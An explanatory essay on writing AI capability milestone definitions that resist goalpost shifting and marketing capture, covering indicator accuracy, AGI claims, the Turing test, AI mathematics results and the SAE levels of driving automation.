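# Defining AI capability milestones that resist goalpost shifting and marketing

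## What a capability milestone definition is and how it fails

A capability milestone is a claim that a machine can now do a stated thing, for example that a car can drive itself or that a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as able as people at most mental work. Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but notes on the support page of the same name that its features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

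The difference matters to anyone who relies on the name. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses the software to run errands and visit her family. Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles car crashes, pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the older people who would gain most from a car that drives itself are often the least able to supervise one. Investors, lawmakers and forecasters also act on capability claims, often with far more at stake than the price of a car, so some of them try to write down in advance what would count as reaching a capability.

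### The parts of a definition

A milestone definition is a written rule for deciding whether a machine has reached a stated capability. A complete definition has four parts. The target capability is the ability or event the author cares about. Since that is usually too broad to observe directly, the author picks an indicator, an observable result that stands in for it. An adjudicator (a person, a panel or the members of a voting body) decides whether the result has occurred. The trigger is the duty, payment or right that takes effect once the adjudicator decides it has.

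OpenAI's internal rule on dangerous hacking ability has all four. The target capability is hacking skill great enough to threaten well-protected computer systems. A model counts as "critical" if it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across such systems without step-by-step human guidance. The indicator is the model's performance in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI is also the adjudicator. As for the trigger, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at this level, to add safety testing, and limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers.

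Many definitions are incomplete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, proposes that government planners rethink their longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. The target is AI that speeds up its own development, and reaching the threshold triggers a change of plan. But it is not obvious who would measure the share of research that AI has automated. The AI companies are best placed to do it, as the RAND team acknowledge, but they may be reluctant to develop or share the figures because they worry about competitors, regulators and their reputation. An outsider would have to guess from indirect signs.

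The launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 produced an even less well-defined claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company made no official declaration, as Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that Franzen (2026) set beside the new claim in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Brockman did not measure Astra against that definition. In an account that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".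 His claim therefore had a target capability but no agreed indicator, particular adjudicator or trigger. Without these, nobody can show the claim to be false or make much use of it.

### Who gains from an early or a late declaration

Sellers have the most obvious reason to declare a milestone early. At Tesla, chief executive Elon Musk's pay package depends in part on subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*. Companies raising money have a similar incentive. Musser estimates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and a company that seems to have reached AGI can expect a better reception from investors than one still working toward it. Forecasters who publicly predicted an early date, or who hold a bet that pays out on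 "yes", would also like the adjudicator to read the evidence generously. Sarma and colleagues add a less direct worry about prediction markets, where people trade on the answers to such questions. Traders with stakes in AI companies may try to move the price to shape what the public believes about AI timelines, and this takes little money on distant questions with few traders.

The pressure to declare a milestone late gets less attention. A company that must take costly precautions once its model crosses a threshold has reason to find that the model has not crossed it, or to avoid measuring. A business partner whose rights lapse when AGI arrives has reason to dispute that it has arrived, and OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft gave the term this kind of contractual weight. A critic who has said publicly for years that machines cannot do a certain thing is less embarrassed if it turns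 out not to count. Musser describes this behavior across a whole field, with researchers redrawing the boundary between machine and human after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, to keep the two apart. AI companies, in Musser's account, are now trying to collapse that distinction.

One company can face both pressures at once. Tesla benefits from the name "Full Self-Driving" when it advertises, but after a crash it benefits from saying the car does not fully drive itself, because a driver who had a duty to supervise carries part of the blame. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, calls for a fully attentive driver who is ready to act immediately at all times. In 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot, the company's more basic system, partly responsible for a fatal crash. Tesla's own schedule still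 puts the real milestone in the future. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company promised driving without supervision in customers' cars for the following year, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

An adjudicator's stake in the outcome doesn't necessarily determine the verdict. OpenAI judged its own model to be at the critical level for hacking and accepted a delay, which is hard to explain if companies always put off declarations that hurt them. It may have helped that the "critical" label also shows customers how powerful the model is. A stake is still a reason to check who the adjudicator is, and what they stand to win or lose, before relying on the verdict.

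### Four failures

The plainest failure is ambiguity, where a definition can be read in several ways that lead to different verdicts. OpenAI's charter is a standard example. Sarma and colleagues observe that its phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. A reader who counts only work done at a computer and one who also counts plumbing and nursing could disagree about the same model without either making a mistake. Wording greatly affects even specialists' answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor", though most people would take those two phrases to mean nearly the same thing.

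An indicator can also be clear but inaccurate. Everyone agrees on whether the result occurred, but a system can produce it without having the capability, or have the capability without producing it. Attempts to remove ambiguity often cause this failure. Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check, and such criteria cover less than the broad idea did. The RAND team suspects that this makes prediction markets give earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys do, since narrower criteria are easier to meet. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model have a similar weakness. Officials can administer them fairly easily, but the amount of computation does not determine what a model can do, and a developer can deliberately stay just under the threshold.

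The third failure is marketing capture, in which sellers apply a term more and more loosely until buyers can no longer rely on it to mean what its definition says. A precise definition does not prevent this. Tesla's support page states clearly that the car is not autonomous, but the product name stretches the term and reaches many more people than the page does. Siegler argues that AGI has also become a marketing term, and that Brockman was using it as one.

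The last of the four is revision after the fact, where someone sees the result and then changes what counts as success. This is goalpost shifting when it is done to protect a conclusion already held. Enthusiasts can do it as well as sceptics. An enthusiast might, for example, lower the bar after a disappointing result. Some revisions are honest, because a test can turn out to be a bad one, but outsiders may be unable to tell these from self-serving ones.

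Ambiguity and a poor indicator can spoil a definition even when nobody involved has a stake in the result. Stretching and goalpost shifting require someone with something to gain, but vague wording makes them much easier, which is a good reason to deal with the wording first. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) considers a target well specified if the judges will not later ask "what did you mean?" He credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with a version called the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking for clarification.

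### When an indicator is accurate

For the indicator, Dafoe gives a condition in terms of probability. Let E be the important event, either already here or close, and let Y be the indicator's being reached. Then two quantities should both be near 1:

- P(Y | E), the probability that the indicator is reached, given that the event has happened or is near;
- P(not Y | not E), the probability that the indicator is not reached, given that the event is not near.

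Dafoe describes two ways an indicator can fall short. People can "game" an indicator if they can reach it while the event is still far off. An indicator is noisy if it depends on things unrelated to the event, such as whether researchers happen to adopt a particular test as a symbol and put a lot of effort into it.

"Near 1" is a stricter demand than it looks. Suppose that, before any test, the event has a probability of 10%. Suppose also that the indicator comes out positive in 95% of the cases where the event is real and in 10% of the cases where it is not. Most people would call that a good test. In 1,000 such cases the event is real in 100, and the indicator picks up 95 of them. It also comes out positive in 90 of the other 900. So there are 185 positives, of which 95 are genuine:

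P(E | Y) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.185 ≈ 0.51

A positive result therefore puts the probability of the event at about 51%. A negative result is much more informative, putting it at about 0.6%. If the indicator caught every real case, the probability after a positive result would rise only to about 53%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 91%. When a milestone is still unlikely, its author should therefore focus mostly on how the indicator could be reached without the capability.

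These percentages are invented. The true ones are unknown for most AI milestones, so an author usually has to argue for the two rates instead of measuring them. AGI will not arrive repeatedly, so nobody can count false alarms across many cases. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The rates also change once people know about the indicator. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. They look for the easiest way to produce the result, which often doesn't require the capability that the result was supposed to indicate.

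This has happened with AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. According to the RAND review, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Saturation alone might only show that the models improved. Contamination is stronger evidence. Researchers have found questions from widely used tests in the data on which models train, so a high score partly reflects memory.

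In the example above, suppose that developers who want an early declaration work on the indicator until it is positive in 30% of the cases without the capability, up from 10%. The probability of the event after a positive result is then 26%. Pressure for a late declaration lowers the share of real cases that the indicator detects. If companies that would face new duties hold back results, so that the indicator detects only half of the real cases, the probability of the event after a negative result is nearly 6%, about ten times the earlier figure.

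## Goalpost shifting and fair revision of a test

When a machine passes a test that people took seriously, some of them decide the test was poor. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the usual complaint about this from a friend of the author, who argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike and that the standard rises each time AI improves. This pattern, which Musser traces from chess to chatbots, is commonly called the AI effect.

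Goalpost shifting means changing a test after seeing the results in order to protect a conclusion already held. A fair revision also comes after the results, but it is made because they showed that a system can pass the test without having the capability. In terms of Dafoe's two conditions, the reviser has learned that P(not Y | not E) is further from 1 than it seemed.

### The accusation, premise by premise

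Spelled out, the accusation has three premises:

1. The speaker said that doing X requires intelligence.
2. A machine did X.
3. The speaker now denies that X requires intelligence.

The accuser also assumes a motive, which is that the speaker changed position to avoid calling the machine intelligent.

Often the two statements come from different people. If one researcher says in 1960 that X requires intelligence and another says in 2000 that it doesn't, the field seems to have changed its mind although neither researcher did. The original statement may also have meant something other than that X requires intelligence. "An intelligent machine would be able to do X" makes X a requirement, possibly one of many, so a machine that does only X doesn't contradict it. "No machine will do X for fifty years" is a forecast, and someone can get the date badly wrong without having claimed anything about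 intelligence.

Whether the machine really did X also needs checking, since it may have done an easier version, or done it with help.

Even if all three premises are true, the change of mind can be rational. If X requires intelligence and a machine did X, the machine is intelligent. Someone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise, and how much doubt should go where depends on what they believed before. Suppose an observer thinks a machine has a 10% chance of having some capability. Independently, the observer gives a 70% chance that a test is sound, meaning that nothing without the capability can pass it. If the test is unsound, half of the systems without the capability would pass. Systems with the capability pass 90% of the time in either case. The machine then passes:

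P(capability | pass) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.090 / 0.225 = 0.40

P(test unsound | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50) / 0.225 = 0.162 / 0.225 = 0.72

With these invented figures, the observer should raise the probability that the test is unsound from 30% to 72%, but should also think the machine four times as likely as before to have the capability. A goalpost shifter makes only the first adjustment. This is hard to detect from one remark, but someone who has discarded five tests in a row and is exactly as doubtful about machines as at the start has probably been doing it.

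### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, largely by examining around 200 million positions per second. Few people concluded that it was intelligent. This is weak evidence of goalpost shifting, because most of the people who dismissed Deep Blue had not made the 1958 claim.

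The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is a better case, since he did make both statements. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. All three premises hold, yet this looks like a fair revision. Deep Blue could only play chess, and anyone could see how it played so well without general intelligence. Hofstadter also admitted he had been wrong, which goalpost shifters tend to avoid.

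### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators cannot reliably identify the human, the machine passes. Turing thought people would then have no grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine.

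Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first pass by any system in a controlled Turing test with two witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses, a person and an AI system, side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Some models received only a minimal instruction to pass as human. Others were also given the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could identify a weak system. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the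 human.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Whether a model passes depends on the threshold. Jones and Bergen required that interrogators pick the model as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. Both models met this threshold in both groups when they had the persona, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Some later writers have treated this as a pass mark, equivalent to a 30% rate for the machine. On the overall figures, both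 models exceed it even without the persona.

A rule that counts "no significant difference" as a pass is also statistically weak, because small experiments rarely find significant differences. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish in which a language model met a preregistered criterion. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is very close to guessing, but with so few games it is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The San Diego result is much more convincing because that test had more games and included a comparison with ELIZA.

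A machine did pass the usual form of the test, so the remaining argument is about what the test measures. The main objection is much older than the result. *Beyond the Turing test*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports that critics were writing in the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled, and that the field had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The new data partly support the critics. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, in part because some interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They don't think simple tricks explain everything, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Someone who argued in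 2015 that machines lacked intelligence *because* they could not pass, and who now calls the test meaningless, cannot claim to have held the objection before the result.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI rounded the score to 98% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

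OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, so it is reasonable to suspect that its models learned the answers. Epoch AI can test this because it withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but leaked answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once, five were withheld. These checks cover models earlier than Astra, but anyone who still attributes the results to leaked answers now needs positive evidence.

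FrontierMath's problems were chosen to test AI. Open problems in mathematics are a useful complement because mathematicians chose them for other reasons, usually decades earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous of the recent results is the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal Claude models in November 2026.

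A yardstick like this avoids a problem with lists that companies choose, which is that the success rate depends heavily on which problems are included. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts that rate at about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Older lists have limits too. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the AI evaluator METR, describes the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists, such as Hilbert's, as a crude metric. Ranking problems by mentions also measures attention rather than difficulty.

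Counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. Both counts therefore contradict the objection that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which is one way to discount its results.

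Few tests of AI have verdicts as firm as these. About 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this can be a small job. The statement of one major result on the way to the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the relevant function. Since nobody can plausibly say that the machine failed, people now argue about whether the results matter.

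Some of that argument looks like goalpost shifting. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found almost all of the field's major open problems on OpenAI's list. Wu recalls in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that on the same day some people were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. It would be easy to check how those people had described the problems in their papers and grant applications. Others complained that the results have no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) agrees that he knows of no direct application but thinks the complaint misunderstands how mathematics progresses. Few people had required proofs found by humans to be practical.

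Other responses concede the capability. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, writes that the goal of mathematics must always be human understanding, but he does not use this view to deny what the machines did. He also writes that an era is ending in which solving problems set mathematicians apart. A month before OpenAI's release, Tao (2026) had already described which problems deserve attention. He wrote that anyone can invent open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that most of them lead to no further insights or connections. Because this standard predates the release, a critic can use it to discount an AI result without seeming to have invented it for the occasion. The same critic must then accept results that do lead to further insights or connections. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the nine-line theorem, which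 is some evidence that it does.

### Lowering the bar

Enthusiasts shift goalposts when they adopt an easier standard after learning that a machine meets it. OpenAI announced a 99.9% score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives 62.7% for the same model under the benchmark's standard interface and attributes the higher score to a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Testing a model with better software may be reasonable, but someone who had bet on a score of 90% under the standard interface could not use the higher score to claim a win.

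A dispute about how high to set the bar began in February 2026, when four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. The professors argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They say it requires breadth across fields and real competence within them, and that people infer it in one another from behaviour alone.

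They then sort the behavioural evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in a university article about the commentary. The lowest tier is passing for a literate conversation partner. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. In their view, large language models had reached the first two tiers, and most people get credit for general intelligence on weaker evidence. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The mathematical results later that year considerably strengthened the performance evidence and arguably extended it into the highest tier.

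The main replies don't depend on performance, so better scores would not answer them. Several appeared in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed to a change partway through in how the commentary defines general intelligence. It defines the term by comparison with human cognitive tasks. When critics object that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it calls the requirement anthropocentric and notes that people would regard a disembodied alien as intelligent. They probably would, but such an alien would still fall short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint about the commentary, that it slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

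Chen and colleagues exclude physical abilities, arguing that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. That may justify a narrower definition, but it doesn't justify announcing the result under the old one. A reader who understands AGI as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks" could easily read too much into the announcement.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but not that behaviour is weak evidence of it, since no such table could fit in the visible universe. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant. His other argument is stronger. When a person answers well, we think intelligence produced the answer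 partly because we know it came from a human brain. The same answer from a language model may be weaker evidence, because we know that engineers built the model. The probability of a false positive, P(Y | not E), can therefore be higher for a machine than for a person, and taking that into account is not bias. But we can't tell from this argument how much higher it is, and the more varied and original the machine's work becomes, the harder it is to explain as a false positive.

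Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further. Vannacci argues that we know language models work by using statistical methods to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. It is difficult to see how any machine could meet this standard, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. A complete neuroscience might explain human behaviour just as fully, but few people would then decide that humans had never been intelligent. Bergen, one of the four authors, also disputes that the explanation exists yet, because knowing the training procedure does not give us a detailed account of how a model's abilities emerged from it.

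Will Conner's objection on Daily Nous relies on a requirement that a machine could meet. On the view he describes, general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues admit that current models do not set their own goals, but reply that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. Conner objects that this reply needs far more detail and argument than they give it. Until one side supplies that argument, anyone with money or a law depending on the term should write down whether it requires goal-setting.

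### Signs of a fair revision

The best sign that a revision is fair is that the critic gave the reason for it before seeing the result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. He can apply this argument to a benchmark that AI passes in 2026 without changing his position. Similarly, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom built an online list of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, hoping that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. Anyone who was unimpressed when AI began with the obscure ones could point to that plan. Epoch AI had its successor to FrontierMath, a set of unsolved problems, in place by July 2026, two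 months before Astra completed Tier 4. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that it uses mathematicians' opinions to grade these problems by significance.

Stating a position early is not enough if no result could count against it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a thesis from its authors' earlier monograph, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems it would have to reproduce. They can't fairly be accused of shifting the goalposts, since they never offered a benchmark as the goal. But their position would be the same whatever machines did, so it gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether a particular capability has arrived.

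A fair test judges machines and people by the same standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who take a model's failure on scaled-up logic puzzles or altered theory-of-mind tests as proof that it lacks the ability. People's performance on such tasks also varies widely, and we don't conclude that someone who fails a very long puzzle cannot reason. Evidence about how a machine reached its answer can still justify treating it differently, as with Deep Blue. A critic who treats it differently should be able to name that evidence and say what a machine without the suspected shortcut would have to do.

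Finally, the old verdict should stay on record. "GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test with lay judges" remains true even if people change their minds about the test, and critics who want a harder test can add one alongside it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking in which language models judge the importance of open problems, keeps resolved problems available at their original ranks. If a mathematician says that a newly solved problem was never important, anyone can look up how it ranked before it was solved.

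## How the six levels of driving automation are defined

SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, first issued J3016 in January 2014, giving carmakers, lawmakers and journalists a shared written definition of automated driving. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels are still in everyday use. For example, Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, treats Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4 and asks what Level 5 would require.

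SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition, is 41 pages long, and the levels are easy to misread without its definitions. A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the levels "widely (mis)cited" and says that many summaries of the document contain errors.

### The terms behind the levels

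The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. For example, a driver performs the task when slowing behind a cyclist and then moving out to pass. The task excludes decisions about where and when to travel, such as picking a restaurant and looking up the route.

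One part of the driving task is called *object and event detection and response*. A driver does all of it when they see a ball roll out between parked cars, expect a child to follow, and brake. This is much harder than keeping a car in its lane at a steady speed. In an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, calls it the tough part of the technical challenge.

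*Fallback* is the response when a feature can no longer work properly, either because something has broken or the car is leaving the conditions the feature was built for. If cruise control cuts out on a motorway and the driver takes over speed control, the driver has performed the fallback. If the trip can't safely continue, the car needs to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

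The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, including road type, area, weather, speed and time of day. A nervous driver who drives only in daylight and avoids motorways sets similar limits.

### From questions to levels

With these terms, anyone who knows how a feature is meant to work can classify it by asking up to five questions.

1. Does the feature control the steering or the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
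2. Does it control both at once? If it controls only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If a driver has to do some of it, the feature is Level 2.
4. If something fails, or the car is about to leave its operational design domain, can the feature always reach a minimal risk condition by itself? If it sometimes needs a person, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only under certain conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

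The word "sustained" excludes some common driver aids from Level 1 and above. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed but doesn't react to the car in front. Even specialists can misclassify these features. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although SAE excludes it by name as a momentary intervention. The function the paper describes, which keeps the car centred in its lane, is closer to what SAE calls lane centring, which is Level 1.

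| Level | SAE's name | The person's role while the feature is on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with help on steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives, with help on both | Motorway steering and speed control under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | May stop watching the road but must take over on request | A feature for motorway traffic jams |
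| 4 | High Driving Automation | Passenger, or not in the car | A shuttle on a university campus |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Passenger, or not in the car | A car that can go wherever an ordinary driver could |

The role of the person behind the wheel changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3 they no longer have to supervise, but they must notice a request to take over, much as people notice a ringing telephone without listening for it. They must also notice obvious faults such as a burst tyre. After making the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Wendling adds that the system has to handle urgent dangers itself, because nobody can take over fast enough.

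A Level 4 system must always be able to stop safely without a person's help. A system that can pull onto the hard shoulder, but would need help on a bridge without one, is still Level 3. A Level 4 system can still ask someone to drive, for instance where the motorway ends. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, explains that at Level 3 the person has to respond to stay safe, whereas at Level 4 they have to respond only to reach their destination.

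Observers can't always see this difference. A Level 4 car may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its own lane. If a Level 3 car stops in its lane because the person ignored its request, SAE calls the stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it towards the level. The two stops could look identical, which may help explain why the Stanford post singles out "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous.

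Level 5 has limits too. The feature must handle any road and weather in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, so it may pull over in a white-out snowstorm. SAE would also classify a car as Level 5 if it could drive on every road in the United States but stayed out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. This exception is awkward because SAE acknowledges that companies sometimes also restrict Level 4 features for business reasons. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company is limiting a feature by choice or because the feature can't do more.

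### Three cases

General Motors' Super Cruise is Level 2, although it seems more advanced because it steers and controls the speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. None of the five questions is about hands. The driver has to be ready to respond if something falls off the truck ahead, and Wendling points out that Super Cruise doesn't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. A camera therefore monitors the driver's face, and the system turns itself off if the driver stops paying attention. Super Cruise would still be Level 2 after a thousand trips on which the driver never had to step in.

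A taxi that operates in one city with nobody at the wheel is Level 4, as long as it can always reach a safe stop by itself. Only the restriction to one city keeps it from being Level 5. Its level also depends on what staff at a control centre do. Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane, and the taxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone at the centre sends it instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre, SAE calls this remote assistance and the taxi is still Level 4. If that person steers and brakes with a joystick, they are driving remotely, and Wendling says the taxi is then Level 3.

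The document is less strict. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself, and a remote driver then takes it back to the yard. The fourth question is only whether the vehicle depends on a person to reach safety. A taxi that has already stopped safely behind the van arguably doesn't, so two careful readers could disagree about its level.

Under SAE's rules, a prototype of the same taxi is Level 4 even if a safety driver watches the road constantly and takes the wheel when the software makes a mistake. This supervision resembles Level 2, but the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the finished feature to do, and the safety driver will have no role in the finished service. SAE covers the training of these drivers in a separate document, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*.

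Without this rule, a company could lower its vehicle's level by putting an employee in the driver's seat. Streetsblog USA's op-ed *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) says companies can still do so through a "level two loophole", in which a company testing more advanced technology calls it Level 2 to avoid regulatory oversight. The op-ed presents this as an example of ambiguity in J3016, but the 2021 edition explicitly states that calling such a vehicle Level 2 is incorrect. The weakness is in enforcement, since J3016 is voluntary and SAE does not police how companies use it.

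The drawback of the rule is that Level 4 covers both a prototype whose safety driver intervenes every mile and a service that has run for years with nobody at the wheel. When a company says it is testing a Level 4 car, the public therefore learns what the company is trying to build, but very little about how close it is.

### What many readers miss

Each level describes a driving automation feature while that feature is switched on. SAE gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. When all of them are off, the driver is at Level 0. A car described as "Level 3" may therefore drive itself only in motorway queues.

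A feature's level describes what the human and the system are each supposed to do, even if one of them fails to do it. Someone who doesn't watch the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is on is still responsible for taking over, even though they can't. A Level 5 feature is still Level 5 if it can't handle one road.

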